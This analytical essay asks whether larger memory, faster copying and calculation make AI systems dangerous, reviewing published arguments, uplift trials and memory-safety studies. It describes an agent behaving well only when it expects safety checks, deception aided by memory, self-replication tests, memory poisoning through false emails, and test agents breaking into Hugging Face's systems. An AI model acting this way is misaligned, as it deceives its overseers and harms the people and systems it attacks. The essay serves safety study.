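Copying has no real human equivalent. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing skilled work, while a second copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Sotala estimates how many copies one mind could make by breaking into other people's computers:

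1. In 2012, about 290,000 volunteers' computers together performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a research project, or about 3.4 billion each.
2. Criminals had taken over as many as 350,000 computers at once, which at that rate would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.
3. If future computers are a hundred times faster, the same number would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁷.
4. If one mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, they could run about 12,000 copies.

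This calculation leaves out memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 2,100 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in its working memory. A network of hijacked home computers would therefore be poorly suited to running today's largest models. The large storage that gives these models an advantage also makes them harder to copy, though a data center could run many copies.

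Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has stressed since 2023 that copies of a model can share what they learn. Identical models can train on different data and combine the changes to their parameters, so each gains what all of them learned. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it. People have to teach each other in words, which is much slower. At 13 bits per second, one published rate for language, a speaker would need more than 9,000 years to convey the 3.8 × 10¹² bits that a trillion-parameter model might hold.

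This is probably the most important advantage on the list, because it lets a group accumulate skill in a way no human group can. But it applies mainly during training. When thousands of copies of a model answer users' questions, one copy learns nothing from another's conversation unless developers train the model on that conversation or the copies share an external memory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that machine minds could benefit from faster hardware, more memory and easy copying. But they expect disaster mainly because they think developers grow AI systems through training without being able to choose precisely what the systems will end up pursuing.

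### From more memory to more danger

The case for treating memory as dangerous has two steps. More memory has to make a system more capable, and the added capability has to make it more dangerous. The first step fails for a pharmacy that doubles the size of its customer database, because it gains storage but no new abilities. The second fails for a chess program that stores more positions, because it plays better but threatens nobody. Both steps hold for a program that sends fraudulent emails, which becomes more effective and more dangerous if it remembers how each victim replied.

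Sotala defines optimization power as an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, including through allies and resources. He thinks the main risk comes from digital minds that have more of this power than humanity and very different goals. Memory and speed add to an agent's optimization power but don't determine its goals.

*Skeptic* explains how even a modest goal could go wrong. Suppose designers ask a highly capable machine to put one strawberry on a plate, and build it to maximize the probability that it has succeeded. It can always raise that probability a little, for example by seizing more computers to check whether the strawberry is there. The argument applies only if the machine is an open-ended maximizer, which many AI systems are not. More memory and speed would help such a machine find and carry out these plans, but it would look for them because of its objective.

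Misuse doesn't require a model to have bad goals, because the user supplies them. But most of what a model stores wouldn't help anyone commit a crime, so the amount it stores is a poor measure of the risk of misuse too.

Greater ability might also not bring greater power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average person in modern America. The genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across an ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge built up over generations and from large numbers of people working together. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. We shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat smarter than one person to match a whole society.

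Grace adds that power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, which people may not grant to machines. This argument is strongest against the idea of a single, slightly superhuman machine taking over quickly. She also notes that elephants don't rule gnats, as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee control. This is much less persuasive, since elephants have little use for ruling gnats.

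This argument is weaker when applied to many machines working together. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If human power comes mostly from sharing knowledge, then Hinton's point about copies concerns the ability that matters most. Large storage and fast copying would matter much more for a society of machines than for one clever machine.

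### What an AI gains from a calculator

People who worry about an AI's arithmetic have to explain what the AI can do that a person with a calculator can't. *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection. The opening post argues that people wrongly expect an AI to have every skill of the computer it runs on. A mind that learns arithmetic from experience might learn it in as roundabout a way as people do. The errors and odd methods of today's language models have largely confirmed this.

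Several commenters reply that the AI could use a calculator. Another points out that people can too, so this gives the AI no natural advantage. Grace argues more generally that AI agents should be compared with people who have the best available tools. An AI agent that made pictures would work much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 with an image generator.

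Commenters on LessWrong answer that an AI would use its calculator with less delay, and that a calculator connected directly to the AI would effectively be part of it. Grace agrees that people who multiply well in their heads do it more smoothly, and so more often, than people who need to get out a calculator. She thinks this helps them with everyday estimates and buying cheaper groceries, but not much with a large financial decision, because anyone would take the time to use a calculator for that.

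A rough calculation supports her. Two eight-digit numbers contain about 53 bits, so a person working at 10 bits per second needs about five seconds to enter them. That delay doesn't matter to someone buying a house. Entering a thousand such calculations one by one would take about an hour and a half, but a person could have a spreadsheet do them all at once.

The AI gains more when each calculation depends on a judgment that a spreadsheet can't make. For example, an agent that bargains with a thousand suppliers might have to read each reply, decide what it means, work out a new price and write back. A person with a calculator would spend most of their time reading and writing, so a faster calculator would hardly help them. The agent has an advantage because it can repeat the whole sequence quickly. Grace similarly expects agents to have a real advantage in fast-moving situations, while people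 with tools might keep up on large, unhurried tasks such as advanced science.

Today's language models usually lack the direct connection that the commenters imagined, and use a calculator much as a very fast typist would. Exact arithmetic therefore adds very little to the danger of an AI, since its opponents can buy a calculator for a few dollars. People would find it harder to match an AI's speed across a whole task.

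### Making AI safer by limiting its memory

If larger memories and faster processing make AI systems more capable, reducing both might make the systems safer. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose this for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has. They use the term "artificial stupidity" for limits that developers deliberately introduce to bring a machine down to human level at a task. Video game designers already do something similar when they make computer opponents miss their first shot to give the player time to react.

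Their proposed limits cover several parts of the system:

- It would have less than 10 Gb of storage, because they consider anything more unsafe.
- Its working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, on the model of Miller's limit of about seven chunks.
- It would take longer over decisions with more possible outcomes, as people do. Choosing among eight equally likely options (3 bits) would add three times as much delay as choosing between two (1 bit).
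- It would be unable to rewrite its own code or buy computing power online.
- It would share some human biases. They suggest, for example, that the planning fallacy would prevent it from successfully planning a takeover.

The last suggestion is hard to believe. People with the planning fallacy underestimate how long their projects will take, but they still finish many of them, including wars and coups. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that an AGI of human intelligence couldn't persuade people to change its code. This isn't safe to assume either, because human swindlers persuade people to do foolish things every day.

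Trazzi and Yampolskiy justify the limit on storage by arguing that an AGI with 10 Gb could keep an offline copy of the English Wikipedia and be "qualitatively superintelligent", since it would have direct access to all human knowledge. The copy wouldn't quite fit, because they put the compressed text at about 12 Gb. More importantly, storing Wikipedia on a phone doesn't make a person superintelligent. A system that can search the internet also doesn't need its own copy.

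They also suggest that an AGI might need much less storage. They write that Turing estimated 10⁷ bits "to be a practical storage capacity to pass the Turing Test", another name for the imitation game, but the sentences they quote from him don't support this. Turing said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, a hundred times as much. He added that 10⁷ "would be a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". That means engineers could build a store of that size in 1950, but he didn't say it would be large enough to play the game well.

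Turing's larger figure, about 10⁹ bits, isn't an estimate for AGI either. He predicted that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying a machine with that much memory after five minutes. A program can do that well without general intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves report that Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent of the judges in such a contest by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian with poor English.

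Their units are also ambiguous. They write 10⁷ bits as "10Mb" and Turing's 10⁹ as "1 Gb", so "b" should mean bits. They also calculate that 10¹⁵ bits of disk space would cost $50,000 at $0.05 per Gb, which is correct only if Gb means gigabits. But the source they cite for the price is titled "Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte", and at $0.05 per gigabyte the same storage would cost $6,250. The size of Wikipedia is also normally given in gigabytes, so the limit of 10 Gb could be in gigabits or gigabytes. The shorter version of their proposal, *Artificial Stupidity*, has the same ambiguity.

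The choice of unit changes the limit by a factor of eight, but large current models exceed it either way:

| What is measured | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Store that Turing called practicable in 1950 | 10⁷ | 0.00125 |
| Turing's upper guess for the imitation game | 10⁹ | 0.125 |
| The proposed limit, if Gb means gigabits | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 |
| The proposed limit, if Gb means gigabytes | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 10 |
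| What a model with 1.05 trillion parameters may retain, at 3.6 bits each | 3.8 × 10¹² | 470 |
| The same model's parameters on a disk, at 16 bits each | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2,100 |

The model takes up 210 times the more generous limit and about 1,700 times the stricter one. Even the information it may retain is 47 times the generous limit and 380 times the stricter one. Nobody has shown that such a model is superintelligent because of its size alone, so 10 Gb is not the point at which storage becomes dangerous.

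A limit on size could still work as a crude limit on ability, since larger models tend to be more capable when developers train them in similar ways. At 16 bits per parameter, a 10-gigabyte limit would allow a model with 5 billion parameters and exclude the largest current models. But engineers can often reduce each parameter to 4 bits with only a modest loss of quality, and then 20 billion parameters would fit. Better training can also make a model more capable without making it larger. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and also control every disk and website that the system could reach.

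A limit on speed has similar problems. The 2018 paper says that replicating all human functions would take about 100 million instructions per second, while *Artificial Stupidity* gives 100 million million for the same estimate. A regulator who used the older number would set the limit a million times too low. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also admit that evolution may not have found the most efficient way to think, so a machine might outperform a person with fewer operations.

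They acknowledge other weaknesses in their plan. It assumes that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks, and a system under such heavy limits might not be generally intelligent at all. They also say that their design couldn't be used to build a safe superintelligence. A machine limited to human speed could still be qualitatively smarter than people, so they rely on limits in its software to prevent that. Safety would therefore depend mostly on those software limits, and nobody knows how to make them reliable.

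### When an agent remembers what it has done

Total storage is a poor guide to what a system can do with its memories. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, is more concerned with one kind of memory, an agent's usable record of its own past actions. He expects such records to make agents much better at planning, partly because memory seems to help humans plan. People with damage to the hippocampus, for example, often imagine future events in little detail. This is suggestive evidence at best for AI, since a program could plan in a different way.

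One of the four risks DeChant describes is deception. An agent can lie without any memory by denying everything, but to keep up a long and complicated deception, it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad also helps a model think, so the experiment can't show that remembering past events caused the extra deception.

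A more ordinary risk is that a machine keeps information people don't want kept, which requires no scheming or even much intelligence. A household robot might record everything a family does, and one member could use the records to spy on the others. The company that made the robot, or a government looking for political opponents, might want the same records.

Memory could also make agents less predictable, because nobody can know before an agent is deployed what it will experience or how it will use those experiences. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the apartment next door. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it goes into the neighbor's apartment and takes sugar, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. He also warns that a collection of recalled events could override an agent's safety training, the way long lists of harmful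 examples in a prompt sometimes do.

The remaining risk is better situational awareness, meaning an agent's ability to connect its general knowledge to its own circumstances. An agent that remembers past safety checks might learn when they usually happen or what they look like, and behave well only when it expects one. This would be especially serious because it would undermine the tests people use to find other dangers. Even without such memories, a model might recognize a test from its content alone.

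The same records could make agents safer. People can't watch everything an agent does, but they could ask it for an account afterwards or search its records for anything suspicious. An accurate history of what an agent did is also the starting point for explaining why it did it. And a government could inspect an agent's memories to check that its owner had used it only for peaceful purposes.

DeChant also argues that an agent's own past may be the easiest information to keep from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, even one that its developers removed from its training data, but its private history is not on the web. This advantage is limited, because an agent that sends emails and changes files leaves traces that it might find later.

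He proposes four principles for designing such memories:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Developers should keep memories in a form that people can separate from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit their own memories.

The third principle favors external memory over parameters, since researchers still can't reliably remove a single fact from a model's parameters. Human memory would fall far short of it, because the brain spreads a single memory over many regions. The fourth principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its reported performance by changing the record instead of its behavior. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly suggest that an AI should be unable to erase its log files.

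Current agents already fit these principles poorly. ARC Prize's standard harness gives models some control over their own notes, and OpenAI's alternative preserves private reasoning that users may be unable to read. Agents can also hardly do long tasks without some summarizing of their records. Developers could allow summarizing and still keep an unaltered log that the agent can't access, but the log would increase the risk to privacy. DeChant acknowledges that memories useful for monitoring an agent can also reveal private information about the people around it, and he leaves open how to balance monitoring against privacy.

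### Planning and strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, first circulated in 2021 and concerns AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It focuses on systems with three properties, none of which is memory. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is reasonably accurate about what the system could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings.

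A pocket calculator has none of these properties. It outperforms the best humans at arithmetic, but skill at arithmetic no longer gives anyone much power because everyone has a calculator. A disk full of scientific papers cannot plan, and a chess program plans only within its game. Even a system with all three properties would not necessarily be dangerous. Carlsmith's argument also requires that it seek power in unintended ways and that people fail to correct it.

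Carlsmith's conditions describe only one kind of danger, though potentially the worst, and some of DeChant's risks fall outside them. The robot that records a family's private life can do harm without planning anything, and the robot that takes the sugar can plan but does not seek power.

The risks of deception and evading safety checks are much closer to Carlsmith's concern. An agent might learn from its training text alone that developers test AI systems and can shut them down. But to carry out a plan over several months, it would need some record of which steps it had finished and what it had told the people around it. That record could be as small as a few pages of notes, which take up only some thousands of bytes, well below any storage limit anyone has proposed.

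## Evidence from trials, safety evaluations and deployed systems

Researchers can test some of these arguments. If stored knowledge is dangerous by itself, questioning a language model should make people much better at potentially harmful work. If the danger depends more on planning and action, it should appear when models carry out long tasks on their own. If an agent's record of its past matters, agents with lasting memory should behave differently from the same agents without it.

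### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial of whether language models help beginners with practical work in virology. The researchers assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups by chance, so that on average the groups would differ only in the treatment. One group of 77 had language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

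For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked independently in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Five tasks together modeled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that is common in research. Participants had safety training but no lessons in technique. They received goals instead of instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the results.

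Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. With a model, 68.8 percent of people succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and was statistically significant. This result is less reliable than it looks, because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created between the two groups.

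Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an unplanned statistical analysis. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95 percent chance of lying in that range if their assumptions hold. If 20 percent of people complete a task with the internet alone, about 28 percent would complete it with a model, with an interval of 15 to 52 percent. So the models of the time may have slightly hindered people or doubled their success rate, but they are very unlikely to have multiplied it by five.

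People with models also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group.

The completion rates of 5.2 and 6.6 percent do not prove that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the low rates observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

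### Why access to facts may not give practical skill

Much laboratory skill is procedural memory, like knowing how to tie a shoe. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

Beginners also had trouble telling good advice from bad. In the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but ordered the right ones about as often. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An experienced biologist would have caught more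 of these errors, so a model with unreliable knowledge may help an expert more than a beginner.

Some people may have used the models badly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Over the course of the trial, people who had the models came to think they helped less, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that they would have helped.

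The trial is a limited test of stored knowledge because everyone had the internet, which already contains a vast amount of biology. The trial measured only what a model adds to the internet. Everyone also had a laptop, so both groups could do exact arithmetic.

The trial used mid-2025 models, so its results don't establish what later ones can do. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, notes that four new leading models came out during the trial. GPT-5 reached the participants only on day 28 of 39. Later models may make fewer errors, and people may get better at questioning them. But a real project could be harder than the trial, whose participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or link the separate tasks into one workflow.

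Biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected a larger effect. In a survey, they predicted that 12 percent of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27 percent with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. They evidently think laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

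### Written work and attacks on computers

Language models help beginners far more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology questions and computer-based design problems to 57 people without expertise in biology. With models, these beginners were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But this comparison may favor the beginners, because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

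Models often did better alone than with a person using them. Hindustan Times reported that on a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22 percent, beginners using models 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. On such tasks, users missed much of what the models could have contributed. An agent that acts on its own answers would avoid this loss, but no user would be there to catch its mistakes.

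The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar benefit for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recreating a virus if they used a model rather than the internet alone. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in likelihood is smaller than the almost fivefold one that Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes. For example, if 20 percent succeeded without a model, their odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54 percent, which is 2.7 times as high.

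Transformer also quotes AISI's statement that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which four people in the model group completed the core sequence. Determining how many of them would have succeeded without the model requires a comparison group.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people carry out cyberattacks, which require no manual skill. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks, and half of them could use AI models. The models did not significantly increase the number of people who completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. These results suggest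 that a lack of manual skill is not the only thing that limits how much models help.

On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding". The models seem to have given them enough basic knowledge, or enough motivation, to get started. In the laboratory trial, people with models also got further but did not finish much more often. Half the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once, which may have reduced the effect.

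| Study | Task | Result with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 5.2% completed it, against 6.6% without |
| Hong and colleagues | Typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Easiest simulated cyberattack, novices | Completion rate 18 percentage points higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
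| AISI | Writing a feasible protocol | 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) |

These studies use different measures, so their effects can't be ranked precisely. But the two clear benefits are both in answering questions and writing plans, and the evidence of benefit is much weaker for completing a long task. Most of the studies had the same models available, so this difference probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models' knowledge.

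### Which abilities have capability thresholds

AI companies have to decide how dangerous a model is without waiting for such trials. The largest ones publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered the same areas as Anthropic's policy, plus cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also addressed, more tentatively, models that might undermine human control. Companies revise these documents often.

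None of these versions has a threshold for how much a model can store or how well it can calculate. Both abilities count only as parts of other capabilities. Stored knowledge counts toward a biological threshold if it helps someone get past an obstacle they couldn't otherwise overcome. Arithmetic is useful in AI research and in laboratories, but people there already have software for it.

AI companies' safety frameworks have a less settled approach to an agent's record of its own past. OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, without the thresholds it sets for biology or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's levels for undermining human control depend on stealth and situational awareness, which DeChant expects episodic memory to improve. A company could therefore treat memory as a source of risk without setting a separate threshold for it.

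In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials of this kind often had only 8 to 10 participants.

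Companies could be criticised for reacting to tests of knowledge when the laboratory trial found little improvement in practice. METR answers that effective safeguards take months to develop. A company that starts only after a trial finds a serious danger may have to either delay a release or rely on safeguards that nobody has tested properly. This is a good argument for preparing early, though it doesn't establish how dangerous any particular model is.

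### Tests of sustained action

By 2025, the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than people with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions testing knowledge of biology. However, when asked to design plasmids (small circular pieces of DNA), models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to put them in the correct order to form a complete design.

AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can finish without human help, based on the time an expert would need. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40 percent. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50 percent success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. In 2026, AISI reported that the doubling time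 had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

One of the institute's most demanding tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. In 2026, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Small chances of error add up here as they do in a long calculation. A model with a 95 percent chance of success at each of 32 independent steps, and no second attempts, would finish only about 19 percent of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so recovering from mistakes may matter as much as avoiding them. They also need to keep track of what they have tried and learned. This makes such exercises a better test of planning and action than any set of questions. But a model that fails one may have lacked knowledge, planned poorly or lost track of its progress, and the final score doesn't show which.

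The software around a model affects these results too. AISI found that the best such software in late 2024 raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. Some of that software helps a model divide up its work or use tools, so testing the model alone can underestimate what people will be able to do with it.

Being able to act dangerously is also different from tending to do so. AISI's tests of self-replication measure whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers. Success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but when AISI published these results, it had no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

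### Agents with and without lasting memory

Lasting memory involves more than a large context window or a search program. Han and colleagues point out that a memory system also has to decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve contradictions and what to delete. Each decision can go wrong, even if every stored fact was true and harmless when the agent recorded it.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as harmless memories accumulate. In its example, a patient's private information leaks without any attack on the system. An assistant in a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication. The assistant's memory search, working as designed, finds the first patient's notes, and the assistant includes them in its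 reply.

Counting such failures over time would not prove that memory causes them. When the researchers ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, a company then approaching collapse, violations accumulated both with and without memory as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails, the researchers copied an agent's memory every 200 messages or other interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the agents save anything from the tests.

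A violation counted as caused by memory only if the agent's answer was unsafe with its memory, the same model's answer was safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in memory. A language model judged whether answers were unsafe, and it agreed with human judges about 91 percent of the time.

The share of requests that led to such violations generally rose as memory grew. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university office, the share reached about 30 to 50 percent for memory systems that searched widely through old material. It usually stayed between 10 and 20 percent for a system that kept only recent material. Shuffling the order of past interactions reduced the effect for some systems but did not remove it, so the accumulated content was probably the main cause.

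Summaries could also turn separate facts into a general rule. In one case, an agent read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It saved a summary giving a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email. An exact copy of both emails would have taken more space but kept the two cases separate.

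The researchers chose many of the requests because at least one memory system had already failed on them in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often deployed assistants fail. A random set of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The definition also leaves out cases in which memory made an answer safer, but in a separate comparison of all violations, agents with memory still did worse than agents without it.

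The second part of the study used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer with access to files and passwords. In each of 20 tests, the agent's memory contained a note describing a routine that would expose a password or similar secret. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed secrets more often as more notes were added, and none ever pointed out the danger. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. GPT-5.4 exposed secrets in 10 percent of tests on OpenClaw and 30 percent on SecLaw.

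The added notes, about 80 kilobytes of text, increased violations even though they contained no instructions to expose anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the notes diluted the agent's attention to safety, and that frequent mentions of settings and services made the risky routine seem normal. Both explanations fit the results. Any equally long text might also have had the same effect, in which case the cause would be the length of the context rather than memory itself.

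Developers may be able to catch many of these failures before the agent answers. The researchers built a monitor that compares the request with the retrieved memories and looks for warning signs, such as details about a different person. It caught 97 percent of violations in the medical scenario and 98 percent in the university one. But its reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms in the first scenario and about 60 percent in the second. Such a monitor would be more useful for deciding which memories to withhold or check than for blocking every suspicious answer.

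### False entries and stored preferences

An attacker can also put harmful material into an agent's memory. Suppose an attacker emails an office agent, falsely saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent saves this as a fact. A month later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the money goes to the attacker. A safety test that covered only the employee's conversation with the agent would show nothing wrong with the request.

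*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists this sort of delayed attack through ordinary conversation among the main risks of persistent memory. It also cites studies in which attackers corrupted an agent's memory or database to change its later behavior, or extracted private information from it, but warns that these findings don't show how common the problems are in deployed systems. It recommends that agents store as little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke.

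Deleting the original entry may not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that poisoned content can persist, spread and be hard to remove. In the bank account example, the agent might already have copied the false number into a summary or sent it to another agent. As Han and colleagues note, external memory can log each entry's source and any deletions. But the log helps only if the software also tracks copies and summaries.

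Even true information about a user can make a model's responses worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models with stored memories about users. In one set of cases, a model could fail by bringing a memory into an unrelated subject, as it would by mentioning a user's illness in a job application. The median failure rate was 53 percent. In another set, memories could lead a model to reinforce a user's existing biases, and the median failure rate was 97 percent. The cases were designed to expose these two weaknesses, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, but the second rate is high enough to suggest that most of the tested models had little defense against reinforcing users' biases.

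These studies support DeChant's concern that memory makes agents less private and less predictable. They provide much less evidence for his more alarming concern that agents would use memory to deceive people or evade safety checks. The agents mostly reused information in the wrong place, which doesn't require a plan or a wish to hide anything.

### What each kind of evidence can isolate

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether access to a model changes what people can do. But access brings stored knowledge, reasoning, image recognition and encouragement all at once, so even a perfect trial of this kind couldn't show which of them helped. These trials are also slow. According to METR, the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, though its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of some major biology tests for models. The same source proposes running such trials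 about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run before each release.

Evaluations are easier to repeat on new models, and researchers can change one component at a time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of memory, because they compared the same model on the same requests with and without memory. To do this, they had to invent most of the workplaces and choose the requests. Their results are good evidence that accumulated memory can cause failures, but weak evidence of how often it does so in a real office.

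Incidents don't involve such artificial choices, but they rarely isolate one ability. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and many of them shared information through a message board. Such a board works as an external memory for the group, so it could let each agent build on what the others had found. To measure how much that mattered, researchers would have to repeat the task without the board. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses provided a similar comparison by giving the same model different amounts of its earlier reasoning.
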